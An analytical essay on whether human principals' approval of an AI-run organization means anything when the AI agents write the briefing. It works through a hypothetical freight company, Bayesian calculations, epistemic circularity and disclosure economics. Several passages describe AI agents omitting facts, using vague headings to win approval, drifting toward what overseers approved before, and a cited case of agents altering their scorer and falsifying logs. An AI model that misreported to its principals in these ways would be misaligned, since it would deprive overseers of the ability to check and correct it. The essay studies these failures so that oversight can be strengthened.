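# Informed Endorsement When an AI-Run Organization Briefs Its Own Principals

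## What is informed endorsement, and where does the circle arise?

Informed endorsement is a test of whether the people someone acts for would approve of that person's conduct if they knew all the relevant facts. Courts apply a version of it to lawyers and company directors, and AI researchers have proposed one for AI systems. The test becomes circular when the party being judged also supplies the facts, as is normal in an organization where AI systems do most of the work and most of the reporting.

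The principals of an organization, a term from agency law, are the people or bodies on whose behalf it acts and who may direct it, such as a firm's owners, its board, or a town's voters. An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or other body in which AI systems make most operating decisions and produce most internal reports. A few companies have begun to try this on a small scale. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal, calls corporations with AI staff "A-corps". It allows for AI workers whose goals clash with the corporation's, provided the corporation limits their permissions and gives them a reason to do the work. An organization is faithful while it still acts as its principals would want, and it has drifted when it no longer does. Under the informed-endorsement standard, conduct is faithful to human direction if the principals would endorse it when fully informed.

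*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a more precise version of the idea, called "informed oversight". It argues that overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI system "knew" when it produced an output and always correctly endorsed that output. Here, "knew" includes habits from training that the system could not put into words, much as people have biases they are unaware of. It excludes anything the system had no inkling of, so an overseer could know all that the system knew, endorse its plan, and still see the plan go wrong. The paper classes that failure as a mistake rather than misalignment.

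### Why not go by instructions, or by actual approval?

The simplest alternative to the standard is to check conduct against instructions, but instructions leave many decisions open. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The agent has to choose the platform, the kinds of transaction, the customers and the marketing. Longer instructions help less than one might hope. *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) considers lenders who try to bind a firm's manager with written conditions. The conditions would have to cover most of what the firm does, and because management never stops making decisions, the lenders could hardly write them all without managing the firm themselves.

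Ordinarily, the principal's continued attention fills the gaps in an instruction. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) takes this point from earlier work that treats AI alignment as an incomplete contract. An AI agent that runs on a schedule keeps working without that attention, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) states that "the agent stores the instruction, not the purpose".

The other rival is to ask the principals and take their answer. But principals are busy and mostly do not know the answer. AI agents already stop to ask their users for approval, which turns users into overseers, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes. The European Union's AI Act expects an overseer to watch for anomalies, resist the habit of trusting the machine, interpret its output, and override it where necessary. Few people with many requests to review come close to doing all this. Sometimes nobody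 asks the principals at all. In a 2026 survey that *Who Can Say No?* cites, 82 per cent of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, though a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey and the figure is rough.

The law discounts uninformed approval for much the same reason. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard statement of the American rules, a principal's consent can excuse an agent's disloyal act only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly and disclosed all the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment (Open Casebook, *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*). Approval after the fact, called ratification, must meet a similar standard. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, an instruction for juries in US federal courts, jurors consider whether the principal had "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

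Conduct meets the informed-endorsement standard if the principals would approve of it when informed, whether or not they actually consented. Conduct can therefore pass when nobody asked the principals about it and fail when they approved it unanimously. These are the standard's two attractions, and both depend on someone being able to say what informed principals would think.

### A freight company

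Suppose a family trust owns a freight company. Three trustees direct the company, so they are its principals. They meet once a quarter, and none of them has worked in freight. AI agents set the prices, choose the suppliers, plan the routes, write the quarterly report and answer the trustees' questions. The company's record is all the logs, files and messages it has produced or kept. Its briefing is everything it tells the trustees about its conduct, through selection, summary and explanation.

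For years, mechanics at the depots have inspected every truck's brakes before a long run, a check that the founder introduced and no regulation requires. In March the agents drop it. The record contains many details about that decision. The inspection cost $310,000 a year, delayed departures by fifty minutes, and found fourteen sets of worn brakes in the past twelve months. The maintenance supplier also checks brakes, but only every six months. Two drivers objected in writing. The pricing agent had been pressing for savings on a route where a competitor had undercut the company's prices.

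The reporting agent selects which of these facts to report, picking sixty entries from the perhaps 200,000 that a quarter produces. It includes the cost, the delay and the absence of accidents since March, but omits the fourteen worn sets and the drivers' messages. Some facts may be lost earlier, because the maintenance agent reports to a planning agent and only the planning agent reports upward. Kolt leaves open whether an AI agent appointed by another AI agent should disclose information only to its appointer or also to the human principal. All of this can happen without bad intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a system that combines the work of others may lack the context behind that work, and compares this to the Challenger disaster, in which senior managers gave too little weight to concerns from below.

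The sixty selected entries are then summarized in two pages. The inspection gets one line, under "Efficiency": "Maintenance checks consolidated; departures 50 minutes faster; annual saving $310,000." Summarizing determines how much space each fact gets, how it is worded and which facts appear beside it. Here, the word "consolidated" doesn't make clear that a safety check has ended.

One trustee does ask what "consolidated" means. The agent replies that the supplier already checks the brakes, so the depot inspection duplicated work. This is an explanation, because it gives a reason and ties the facts to a judgment. The reason may be the one on which the agents acted, or one that the reporting agent put together afterwards. Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that American administrative law requires government agencies to give their true reasons and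 forbids them to make up plausible ones after the event. The trustees cannot tell which kind of reason they have heard. They approve the report after spending four minutes on the item.

The three steps are worth separating because a remedy for one may not help with another. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI fact-checking assistant. People relied on it too much when it displayed its own explanation, confidence and verdict, and their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. So cutting the explanation can help a reader. It would not have helped the trustees much, because sixty entries without commentary would still have omitted the fourteen worn sets of brakes.

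Whether fully informed trustees would have endorsed the change is a separate question, which the story leaves open. The supplier's check might have caught all fourteen in time, and the trustees, knowing everything, might have dropped the inspection themselves, in which case the company is faithful. But if the pricing agent's pressure settled the matter and nobody considered the brakes, the company may well have drifted. The report, the answer and the vote could be identical in both cases.

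### Why the agents write the report

It was reasonable for the trustees to let the agents write the report, since the better-informed party usually does. In Jensen and Meckling's example, investors want detailed accounts to monitor a manager. The manager already collects most of the data for his own decisions and can produce the accounts more cheaply than they can, so it is in his interest to agree in advance to supply them. Agency law also relies on the agent being better informed. As Kolt sets out, an agent must make reasonable efforts to give the principal the facts the principal would wish to have. Legislatures are in a similar position with expert agencies, which they often create because they lack the knowledge to do the job themselves. The case for letting AI agents write the report is, if anything, stronger, since they hold the whole record and can draft one from it at almost no cost.

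In each of these human arrangements, however, someone else helps with the checking. Jensen and Meckling's manager also agrees to have an independent auditor vouch for the accounts. The human agent who relies on a principal's consent bears the burden of showing that disclosure was sufficient, and a court may decide whether it was. An auditor who counts the trucks personally provides an outside reference, meaning information that bears on the organization's conduct but whose content the organization did not control. Without one, the trustees' approval amounts to self-certification, a judgment on a party that rests on information the same party supplied.

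### Three circles

The company's agents can enter the test at three points, and the trouble differs at each.

One place the circle arises is the definition of "fully informed". Nobody can tell the trustees everything in 200,000 entries a quarter, so the phrase has to mean informed of what matters, and someone has to decide what matters. Suppose the trustees reasonably ask the reporting agent to draft a list of the facts they need before they judge a safety decision. The list includes accidents, regulatory breaches and insurance claims, but not defects that mechanics caught in time. The trustees could then receive accurate information on every item and count as fully informed without ever hearing about the worn brakes.

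Google DeepMind's version has the same circularity. It measures completeness by what the system knew, and Kolt notes that how to find out what an AI system knows is an open scientific question. Part of the researchers' plan is to use the AI system itself to make its reasons legible to its overseers. They also describe a hypothetical failure in which an AI city planner fabricates polls and hides complaints because it believes that people would agree with its plan "if they knew better". The planner substitutes its own idea of an informed public for the actual public. Idealization is the general name for replacing actual principals with imagined versions who know more and reason better, and asking what those versions would endorse. Philosophers have worked out several accounts of idealization, and the trustees need to know whether any of them can determine what counts as "fully informed" without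 the agents' help.

Now suppose that outsiders wrote a good list. The trustees still have to learn whether the company meets it, and the agents fill in the answers. In this circle of evidence, the definition is sound but the evidence that the company meets it is weak. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how much more probable it is if the organization is faithful than if it has drifted. If a faithful company and a drifted one would both have sent the line about consolidated checks, the ratio is 1, and the trustees learn nothing about whether the company has drifted by reading and approving that line.

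Checking the briefing against the record may not get the principals out of the circle, because the company keeps the record too. *Who Can Say No?* refers to AI agents that altered the scorer grading them and falsified their own activity logs during an evaluation in July 2026, and contrasts their conduct with a rule from finance: "The trader does not settle their own trades."

An AI system may be able to give useful evidence about its own work. The Google DeepMind researchers put much of their hope in debate, in which two copies of an AI system point out flaws in each other's output before a human judge. They distinguish this from letting a system write its own explanations, which may be convincing but in bad faith. Debate works only if getting away with a lie is harder than refuting one, and researchers are still studying whether it is. The circle therefore leaves open how much this kind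 of approval proves, whether a briefing can win it without making a false statement, and what outside reference would give it weight again.

The third point of entry comes after the vote. The agents keep track of which reports passed and which drew questions. Last autumn's report listed worn brakes depot by depot, and the trustees spent an hour on it and asked for a follow-up. They approved the spring report in minutes. An agent that adjusts its reports to what has worked before will write more like the spring one, even if it isn't trying to hide worn brakes. This is circular because the trustees' approval, which was supposed to be a check on the reporting, also shapes it.

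Developers train language models in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that the raters endorse. This is known to cause sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they already think. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an experiment in which users told a model whether they liked an argument before asking for its opinion, and the model's assessment agreed with theirs 80 per cent of the time. It also describes a hypothetical trading system that earns rewards for profit and is penalised for insider trading only when someone catches it. Such a system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate. Similarly, the reporting agent could come to treat brake defects as clutter that trustees do not want to see, and it would answer sincerely if one of them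 asked.

Approval also gives the agents more latitude. After four quiet quarters, the trustees might raise the agents' spending limit and meet twice a year instead of four times, which leaves fewer chances to ask awkward questions. Ten approvals in a row are not ten separate pieces of evidence, because the first nine influenced the report that won the tenth. The strength of this effect depends on whether AI systems slant what they tell the people they work for, and on what human managers and advisers have done when their own pay depended on the answer.

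## What does an endorsement prove if the organization wrote the briefing?

The trustees' vote on the spring report is evidence about the freight company, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, takes three figures: the probability before the vote that the company is faithful, how often trustees endorse faithful companies, and how often they endorse drifted ones. The figures below are invented.

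Suppose that 80 per cent of companies like this one are faithful, and that trustees endorse 95 per cent of faithful companies and 90 per cent of drifted ones. Out of 1,000 companies, 800 are faithful and 200 have drifted. The trustees endorse 760 of the faithful companies and 180 of the drifted ones, or 940 in total. An endorsement therefore raises the chance that a company is faithful from 80 per cent to 760 in 940, or about 81 per cent.

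Now suppose that drifted companies win endorsement only 30 per cent of the time. The trustees endorse 60 of them instead of 180, and the chance that an endorsed company is faithful rises to 760 in 820, about 93 per cent. Faithful companies win endorsement as often as before, so the endorsement is stronger evidence only because a drifted company would probably have failed to get it.

The likelihood ratio gives the same results in one step. A probability of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying those odds by the ratio gives the odds after the vote. Throughout the table, trustees endorse 95 per cent of faithful companies and the starting probability is 80 per cent.

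| Share of drifted companies that trustees endorse | Likelihood ratio of an endorsement | Probability of being faithful after endorsement | Probability of being faithful after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 81% | 67% |
| 60% | 1.58 | 86% | 33% |
| 30% | 3.17 | 93% | 22% |

When the two rates are equal, the vote proves nothing, however careful the trustees are. Suppose a retired auditor joins them, reads every line and votes against anything vague. The endorsement rate might fall from 95 per cent to 50, but if the drifted company's two pages are as tidy as the faithful company's, it falls equally for both and the ratio is still 1. Her care would help only if the two briefings differed in some way she could notice, and the agents decide what goes into them. A drifted company can match the faithful company's rate without one false sentence, for instance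 by leaving out the fourteen worn sets of brakes, and the trustees need information from elsewhere to bring its rate down.

Repeated approval adds little evidence that a company is faithful. Assume that principals approve 95 per cent of the time when it is faithful and 90 per cent when it is not. Even if every quarterly vote were separate evidence, ten approvals in a row would raise the probability that the company is faithful only from 80 per cent to 87. Reaching 95 per cent would take twenty-nine approvals, or more than seven years of meetings. The real gain is smaller because earlier approvals shape later reports and a company that was faithful in the first year may have drifted by the seventh.

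### What a refusal proves

Suppose 800 of 1,000 companies are faithful and 200 have drifted, and trustees endorse 95 per cent of the faithful ones and 90 per cent of the drifted ones. They then refuse 40 faithful companies and 20 drifted ones, so a refused company has a 67 per cent chance of being faithful. A refusal lowers the estimate by thirteen points from 80 per cent, while an approval raises it by one. The difference can be much larger. If trustees endorsed every faithful company and 98 per cent of drifted ones, an approval would leave the estimate at about 80 per cent, while a refusal would prove that the company had drifted. Only about one vote in 250 would be a refusal. Trustees who have learned to discount approvals should still take an unexpected refusal seriously, because something must have reached them despite the company's control over the briefing.

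In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum starts from an old idea in the philosophy of knowledge that an investigation can't support a conclusion it couldn't have undermined. He imagines a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if the rumour is right, and to make up convincing ones if it is wrong. The king will hear such stories either way, so he has no more reason to believe the rumour afterwards, even if every story was true. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation.

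Bayes' rule has the same consequence. The estimates after approval and after refusal, weighted by how often each occurs, must average out to the starting estimate. Here 94 per cent of votes end in approval, which raises the estimate to 81 per cent, and 6 per cent end in refusal, which lowers it to 67, so the average is about 80. If no vote could end in refusal, approval would leave the trustees' estimate at 80 per cent.

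A refusal may even count in a company's favour. The trustees questioned last autumn's candid report but approved the sparse spring one. Suppose trustees generally react this way, and endorse 95 per cent of drifted companies but only 80 per cent of faithful ones, because faithful companies report bad news. If a company initially has an 80 per cent chance of being faithful, an approval lowers that chance to 77 per cent and a refusal raises it to 94 per cent. Trustees who took approvals as reassurance would be wrong about the direction of the evidence as well as its size.

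### Checking a source against itself

These calculations assume that someone knows the two rates, but the trustees don't have a thousand companies to count. To argue from experience instead, that the agents' reports have always been accurate and any drift would have shown by now, they need some way to tell that the past reports were accurate. If they rely on later reports by the same agents, their argument suffers from epistemic circularity, the use of a source of belief to establish that the same source is reliable.

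The philosopher William Alston gave the term this meaning. His *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) considers how one might show that sense perception is reliable. One person believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and another looks out and confirms it. If 97 per cent of a large sample of such beliefs pass the check, sense perception seems to be reliable, but every check used sense perception. Alston distinguishes this from logical circularity, where the conclusion is itself one of the premises. Here the reliability of sense perception is not a premise, but people have to take it for granted, at least in practice, before they can accept the premises.

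Alston thinks the argument can still give people good reason to accept its conclusion, provided that sense perception is in fact reliable and that they may trust it without first proving that it is. It can't persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion, because that person will doubt the premises as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes his later remark that even crystal-ball gazing, if it happened to be reliable, could establish its own reliability in this way. The entry also cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. Honest men and liars would both answer yes, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

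Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, from 2000, is closer to the trustees' situation. Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no evidence about whether it is. When it reads "full", she believes the tank is full. She then reasons that the gauge read "full" when the tank was full, and counts this as a correct reading. She does the same with each day's reading. After ten days the gauge has a perfect record by her count, and she concludes that it is reliable without ever looking in the tank. Vogel calls this bootstrapping. He used it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, because each step of Roxanne's reasoning is reliable and yet her conclusion doesn't seem justified.

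The agents write the quarterly reports and also fill in the company's online dashboard. If the trustees compared each report with the dashboard, found punctuality of 96 per cent in both, and after four quarters concluded that the reports were accurate, they would be bootstrapping.

Stewart Cohen (2002) calls the broader trouble the problem of easy knowledge. In his example, his son worries that a table in a furniture shop only looks red because red light is shining on a white table. The father answers that the table is red, so it is not a white table under red light. The inference is valid, but it gives the son no reason to stop worrying. Cohen finds this problem in any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know that it is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difficulty with the opposite rule, which requires people to establish that a source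 is reliable before they use it. They would need a second source to establish the first, then a third to establish the second, and would eventually run out. Anyone who always followed the rule would therefore know nothing.

The trustees can check the briefing without bootstrapping. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise sound argument for its reliability draws on that source, and he thinks sense perception and memory are probably basic. A company's briefing is not basic, because people can check it in other ways. Roxanne can put a dipstick in the tank, and a trustee can drive to a depot and look at a truck. The trustee would still be trusting her own eyes, but she would no longer be trusting the agents.

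Michael Bergmann's distinction between benign and malignant circularity (2004) helps to determine when she ought to make the trip. On his account, as the encyclopedia presents it, the difference depends on whether the person has doubts. Someone who believes that her colour vision is faulty, or who has considered the question and suspended judgment, loses her justification for her beliefs about colours and can't regain it by relying on them. Where no doubt has arisen, the circle can be harmless. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), Bergmann also argues that people don't in fact doubt their own faculties, so circular beliefs are rarely needed to resolve such doubts.

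People do doubt organizations, however. A trustee who reads that the price of diesel rose by 4 per cent can ordinarily believe it. But if she wants to know whether the company is still faithful, she must also ask whether its briefings are slanted, since a drifted company might well slant them. The circle is then malignant, and no further briefing can settle the question. The trustee who asked about the word "consolidated" could have been in either position. If she just didn't know what it meant in the freight business, the agent could explain it, but if she suspected that it was meant to hide something, an answer from the same agent should not have reassured her.

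Roxanne's case is a problem for this distinction. Neither she nor anyone else doubts the gauge, yet it seems wrong that ten of its readings could teach her that it works. Similarly, trustees aren't justified in trusting the agents just because they have never questioned them, and four uneventful quarters are a poor reason to raise a spending limit.

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues, with some qualifications, that if a source's reliability is open to question, it is illegitimate to rely on its testimony about anything, including itself. On this view, the trustees could not solve the problem by distrusting the agents only about the agents' own conduct. His rule seems too sweeping for an organization, since the agents may have some incentive to play down worn brakes and none to misstate the price of diesel. But the trustees would need a reason from outside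 the briefing to believe the agents about diesel and not about brakes.

Barnett also gives an example of how much a self-report can show. A traveller called Raymond visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and the stranger says yes. Knights and knaves would always say yes, and a fool would say yes half the time. If Raymond first thought the three types equally likely, he should now put the probability at 40 per cent for a knight, 40 for a knave and 20 for a fool. The answer makes it less likely that the stranger is a fool, but it doesn't help Raymond tell whether he is a knight or a knave.

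Trustees can check for carelessness in the same way. Careless agents contradict themselves, get totals wrong and leave out trucks they listed a page earlier, so a long series of consistent reports is some evidence against carelessness. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends this sort of inference. A witness's claim to be reliable doesn't show that they are, but a critical listener can learn something about their reliability from a rich body of testimony. The method works less well for detecting a steady slant, which need not produce contradictions.

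### One record, two companies

Instead of relying on the briefing, the trustees could buy a monitor, a program that reads the company's whole record and judges whether the company has drifted. *The Ineliminable Anchor*, an October 2026 preprint by Li, Liu and colleagues, proves a limit on what such a monitor can do. In the paper, the record covers every input, intermediate state, output and log that the system can read, and drift is a departure from the standard the principal set.

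Their Proposition 1 assumes two possible runs of a system that leave exactly the same record, although the system has drifted in only one of them. No monitor that reads only the record can certify both runs correctly, because it receives the same input in both cases and must return the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record. A more intelligent monitor doesn't help either, because the proof sets no limit on how much computing the monitor can do.

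Li and colleagues describe a coding agent that should update a particular service and reaches it through an alias, a label that stands in for the service's real identity. If the alias points to a different service, the agent can update the wrong one while every command and response looks the same. The freight company might have a similar problem if its agents send maintenance work to "approved supplier 114", a garage that the trustees approved. If the garage changed hands and the new owner signed the brake certificates without inspecting anything, the company's record would contain the same orders, certificates and payments as if nothing had changed. Google DeepMind's researchers would probably call this a mistake, since no agent suspected it. On the preprint's definition it can still be drift, because the label now refers to something the trustees never authorized.

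The preprint gives a less hypothetical example. The Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte that contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. The fabrication came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. People can't tell a good fabrication from a real quotation just by reading such a report closely, so someone has to look up the judgment.

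Proposition 1 concerns certification with no false alarms and no misses, so a single ambiguous pair of runs is enough to rule it out. Records can still be good evidence. Suppose a monitor passes every faithful company and catches 90 per cent of drifted ones, while the other 10 per cent leave records that look exactly like a faithful company's. Proposition 1 applies to this monitor, but a pass would still raise the trustees' estimate that their company is faithful from 80 per cent to 98. Li and colleagues accept that statistical monitoring of this kind can be useful. But measuring the 90 per cent catch rate requires examples of companies whose true state is known in some other way. The trustees lack the same kind of knowledge about their own votes.

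The preprint also leaves open how often ambiguous pairs occur. Designers have to establish whether each system has one, and where the record alone settles a question, such as whether the accounts add up, a monitor can certify the answer. Outside information resolves an ambiguous pair only if any two possible runs that match on both the record and that information also match in drift. The information need not come from a person, and a sensor on the brakes that sends its readings straight to the trustees might be enough. The preprint's broader claim that human judgment is "ineliminable" depends on a separate argument about who has the authority to set and revise a system's goals.

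The trustees, who have only a two-page briefing, are worse off than any of these monitors. The agents write the briefing from the record, so companies with identical records can send identical briefings, and so can many companies with quite different records. A monitor with access to the whole record could at least have found the fourteen worn sets of brakes.

### Ministers and their officials

One might object that all delegation is like this. A minister can't visit every school and an owner can't check every invoice, so both approve what their subordinates tell them, and governments and firms still function. Max Weber described the minister's predicament a century ago in *Economy and Society*. Officials have technical training and also learn facts on the job that nobody outside the office knows, which they tend to keep to themselves. The politician nominally in charge is an amateur dealing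 with experts.

The economist William Niskanen added a motive in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In his model, the heads of government bureaus want larger budgets, and the legislature that funds a bureau doesn't know what its services cost. The bureau has a good idea of how much the legislature would pay, so it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of services at an inflated price, and the legislature accepts. The vote is sincere, but the bureau ends up larger than the legislature would have wanted had it known the costs. Political scientists have disputed how many officials pursue budgets this way. Where they do, a legislature can approve both honest and padded requests, so its approval does little to distinguish them.

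An endorsement based on the organization's own briefing is weak evidence, even though principals have long relied on such briefings. When a minister approves a programme on the word of the officials who run it, that approval is weak evidence too, and governments don't rely on it alone. American administrative law, as Caputo describes it, adds checks from outside the agency. Judges who can't tell whether a technical decision was correct can still check whether the agency considered all the evidence before it. An agency that wants to make a new rule must also notify the people concerned and let them comment, and those people often have local knowledge that the agency lacks.

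When one AI system writes every report, the principals have fewer separate sources. A transport minister hears from departments that compete for the same money, and from officials with careers, friends and grudges of their own, some of whom keep copies and a few of whom talk to journalists. Suppose three officials each report on an organization, and each would clear a faithful one 95 per cent of the time and a drifted one 60 per cent of the time. If they work independently, three clearances raise the probability that the organization is faithful from 80 per cent to 94. If one AI system writes all three reports with the same slant, they count as a single report, and the probability rises only to 86 per cent. Real cases fall between these figures. Officials in one of Niskanen's bureaus share an interest in its budget, and several AI agents may not make quite the same errors, but agents built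 on one model are likely to be nearer the lower figure.

In a company run by people, the two drivers whose objections never reached the trustees would have had other ways to reach them. They might have found a depot manager who agreed with them and whom a trustee would listen to.

Some of the changes could work in the trustees' favour. An AI system can produce the log entries behind any line of a report within seconds and answer a hundred follow-up questions without losing patience. Caputo suggests that people may come to understand the reasons for AI systems' actions better than they have ever understood those of human officials, through interpretability research, which studies models' inner workings, and through monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work. Weber's minister had no comparable methods, and the trustees would benefit from them as long as they didn't have to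 ask the reporting agent for the results.

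## Can a briefing made only of true statements win approval that full knowledge would withdraw?

It can, even when the readers are careful and know that the writer wants their approval. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how far a "sender" who can't lie can steer a "receiver" making a decision. Some of their models concern facts the sender leaves out, others how coarsely the sender reports, and others how the sender interprets facts both sides already have. These correspond to the selection, summary and explanation in the freight company's spring report. I assume for now that the company's agents want the trustees to approve their decisions and never state a falsehood. Whether real AI systems behave this way is a question for experiments.

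### Leaving facts out

The oldest result is optimistic. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed senders who cannot lie but can withhold information, and found that the sender ends up disclosing everything if the receiver is sceptical enough.

Suppose the trustees know that the depots count the worn brake sets they catch each year, and that the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 20. The agents may print the count or omit it, but they can't print a false one. They want the trustees to think the count is low, because a low count makes the inspection look unnecessary.

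If the trustees treated a missing count as average, they would guess ten. Any company with a count of nine or fewer would then do better to print it. The trustees can work this out, so they should take a missing count to be from ten to twenty, which averages fifteen. But then companies with counts from ten to fourteen would also do better to print theirs. The remaining counts, fifteen to twenty, average 17.5, so companies with fifteen, sixteen or seventeen would print as well. The reasoning continues until only a company with a count of twenty gains nothing by printing it, so the trustees should take a missing count to mean twenty.

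Economists call this unraveling. It happens in the trustees' reasoning, so it needn't take several quarters. In practice, they only have to assume that any omitted figure is as bad as it could be. If the freight company's agents had faced such trustees, they would have printed the fourteen, since the trustees would otherwise have assumed twenty.

The argument holds only if the trustees know that the figure exists and which direction is bad, the agents can print it freely, and the trustees can rely on it once it is printed. These conditions are plausible for a blank space on a standard form. But the spring report left out about 199,940 of the quarter's 200,000 entries, and the trustees didn't know what most of them concerned. If they had assumed the worst about every one, they would have refused every report from every company, including the faithful ones, so they could be usefully sceptical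 only about omissions they could identify.

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that unraveling can also fail when the receiver can't tell whether the sender has the information. Someone who doesn't have a figure usually can't prove that they lack it, so a sender with bad news can stay silent and look the same as one with no news.

Suppose that 21 of 42 companies never add up their depots' findings, and the other 21 have totals from 0 to 20, with one company at each number. Companies with totals of 11 or fewer print them, and the rest keep quiet. The trustees then see 30 reports without a total. Twenty-one come from companies that have no total, so the best guess for each is 10, and nine come from companies with totals from 12 to 20, which average 16. The average across all 30 is 354 divided by 30, or 11.8. No company has a reason to change what it does, because one with 11 findings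 looks better than 11.8 by printing its total, and one with 12 would look worse.

Suppose the trustees decide on their best estimate and would keep any inspection that catches more than twelve worn sets a year. When the count is missing, they estimate 11.8 and agree to drop the inspection. They would have refused if they had known the count was fourteen. Nobody lied to them, and they made no mistake in reasoning. On these figures, a company with fourteen worn sets leaves out the count whenever more than one company in five has no total.

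AI agents can add up a column in seconds, so "nobody has totalled it" is a weak excuse, and trustees who know this should be more suspicious of a missing figure. But the mechanics' findings may have been lost before they reached the reporting agent, and the trustees can't tell whether the agent lacks a fact or is withholding it.

Unraveling also requires receivers to draw the right inference, and people often don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game where one player held private information and chose whether to disclose it to another, who then acted on whatever they had learned. Both players also reported their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld closely followed their expectations of what receivers would do, and those expectations were accurate on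 average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information. Dye's uncertainty doesn't explain this, because the senders did have the information.

The researchers found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback, and the trustees don't get it either. They could learn to distrust omissions if they repeatedly found out what the agents had left out, but they meet four times a year and nobody tells them afterwards about the worn brakes. They may be warier than players in a laboratory, since they have legal duties and more at stake, but their document is also much harder to read.

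### One word for good and bad changes

Even if the agents report every change they make, they still decide how much to tell the trustees about each one. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows how much a sender can gain from this choice when the receiver is fully rational.

"Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses a prosecutor and a judge as its main example. Both think that a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He decides how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. If his investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 per cent of defendants. With the investigation that produces the most convictions, she convicts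 60 per cent, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that he designed the investigation to win convictions.

The freight company example can use the same numbers. Suppose the agents make 100 changes to safety checks over several years, and the trustees would endorse 30 of them if they knew everything. The trustees approve a change if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that it is one of the 30. With no report they would refuse all 100, and with a fully revealing report they would approve 30.

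The agents put all 30 good changes and 30 of the 70 bad ones under the heading "consolidated", and the other 40 bad ones under "discontinued".

| Heading | Changes the trustees would endorse | Changes the trustees would reject | Chance that a change is one they would endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Discontinued | 0 | 40 | 0% |

The trustees know how the agents use the headings. When the trustees see "consolidated", they calculate a 50 per cent chance that they would approve the change if fully informed, which is just enough for them to approve it. They therefore approve 60 changes, and would withdraw half of those approvals with full information.

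Both headings can be true. "Consolidated" could mean that another check on the same part remains, which is true of the brakes because the supplier checks them every six months. The mixture is random in the original model, but any definition that admits three bad changes in every seven has the same effect.

The agents can't get a thirty-first bad change through under "consolidated", because the chance that a change under that heading is good would fall to 30 in 61, and the trustees would refuse them all. The most changes the agents can get through is the number of good changes divided by the confidence the trustees require, here 30 divided by 0.5, or 60. If the trustees held out for 75 per cent, the agents could get 40 changes through, 10 of them bad. At 90 per cent, they could get about 33 through, with about 3 bad. A stricter standard therefore makes the agents report more precisely, as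 long as the trustees still refuse changes that look only somewhat better than even.

If the trustees require 50 per cent confidence to approve a change, the report does not improve their decisions overall. If they refused all 100 changes without reading anything, they would be right 70 times. With the report, they are also right 70 times, on the 40 changes they refuse and 30 of the 60 they approve. Their approval is some evidence that a change is good, since they approve every good change and only 43 per cent of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. That is just enough to raise their confidence in a change from 30 per cent to the required 50.

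The agents may also look candid, because they have volunteered 40 changes that the trustees would reject, and an auditor who checked them would find that all 40 deserved rejection. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, when the sender's optimal report leads the receiver to the action the sender likes least, the receiver can be certain that the action is right. So trustees shouldn't conclude from honest bad news that the good news is equally reliable.

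The reports become less informative when the trustees already trust the agents. If 80 of the 100 changes were good, the trustees would approve everything without a report, and the agents would gain nothing by telling them more. They would lose an approval whenever a detail lowered the apparent chance that a change was good to below 50 per cent. The agents would therefore do best with a vague report, and the 20 bad changes would go through.

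This assumes that the agents commit to a reporting rule before they know which changes will come up, and that the trustees know the rule. Without a commitment, agents with a bad change to report would be tempted to call it "consolidated" as well. Once every change had the same heading, the trustees would learn nothing from it and would refuse all 100. The agents therefore benefit from committing. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a weaker assumption gives the same outcome. The sender may conceal a result after seeing it, as long as the receiver can verify whatever the sender does disclose and knows which reporting rule the sender chose. They also show that no other form of communication in their setting gives the sender more, so 60 approvals is the most that the agents can get from trustees who reason correctly.

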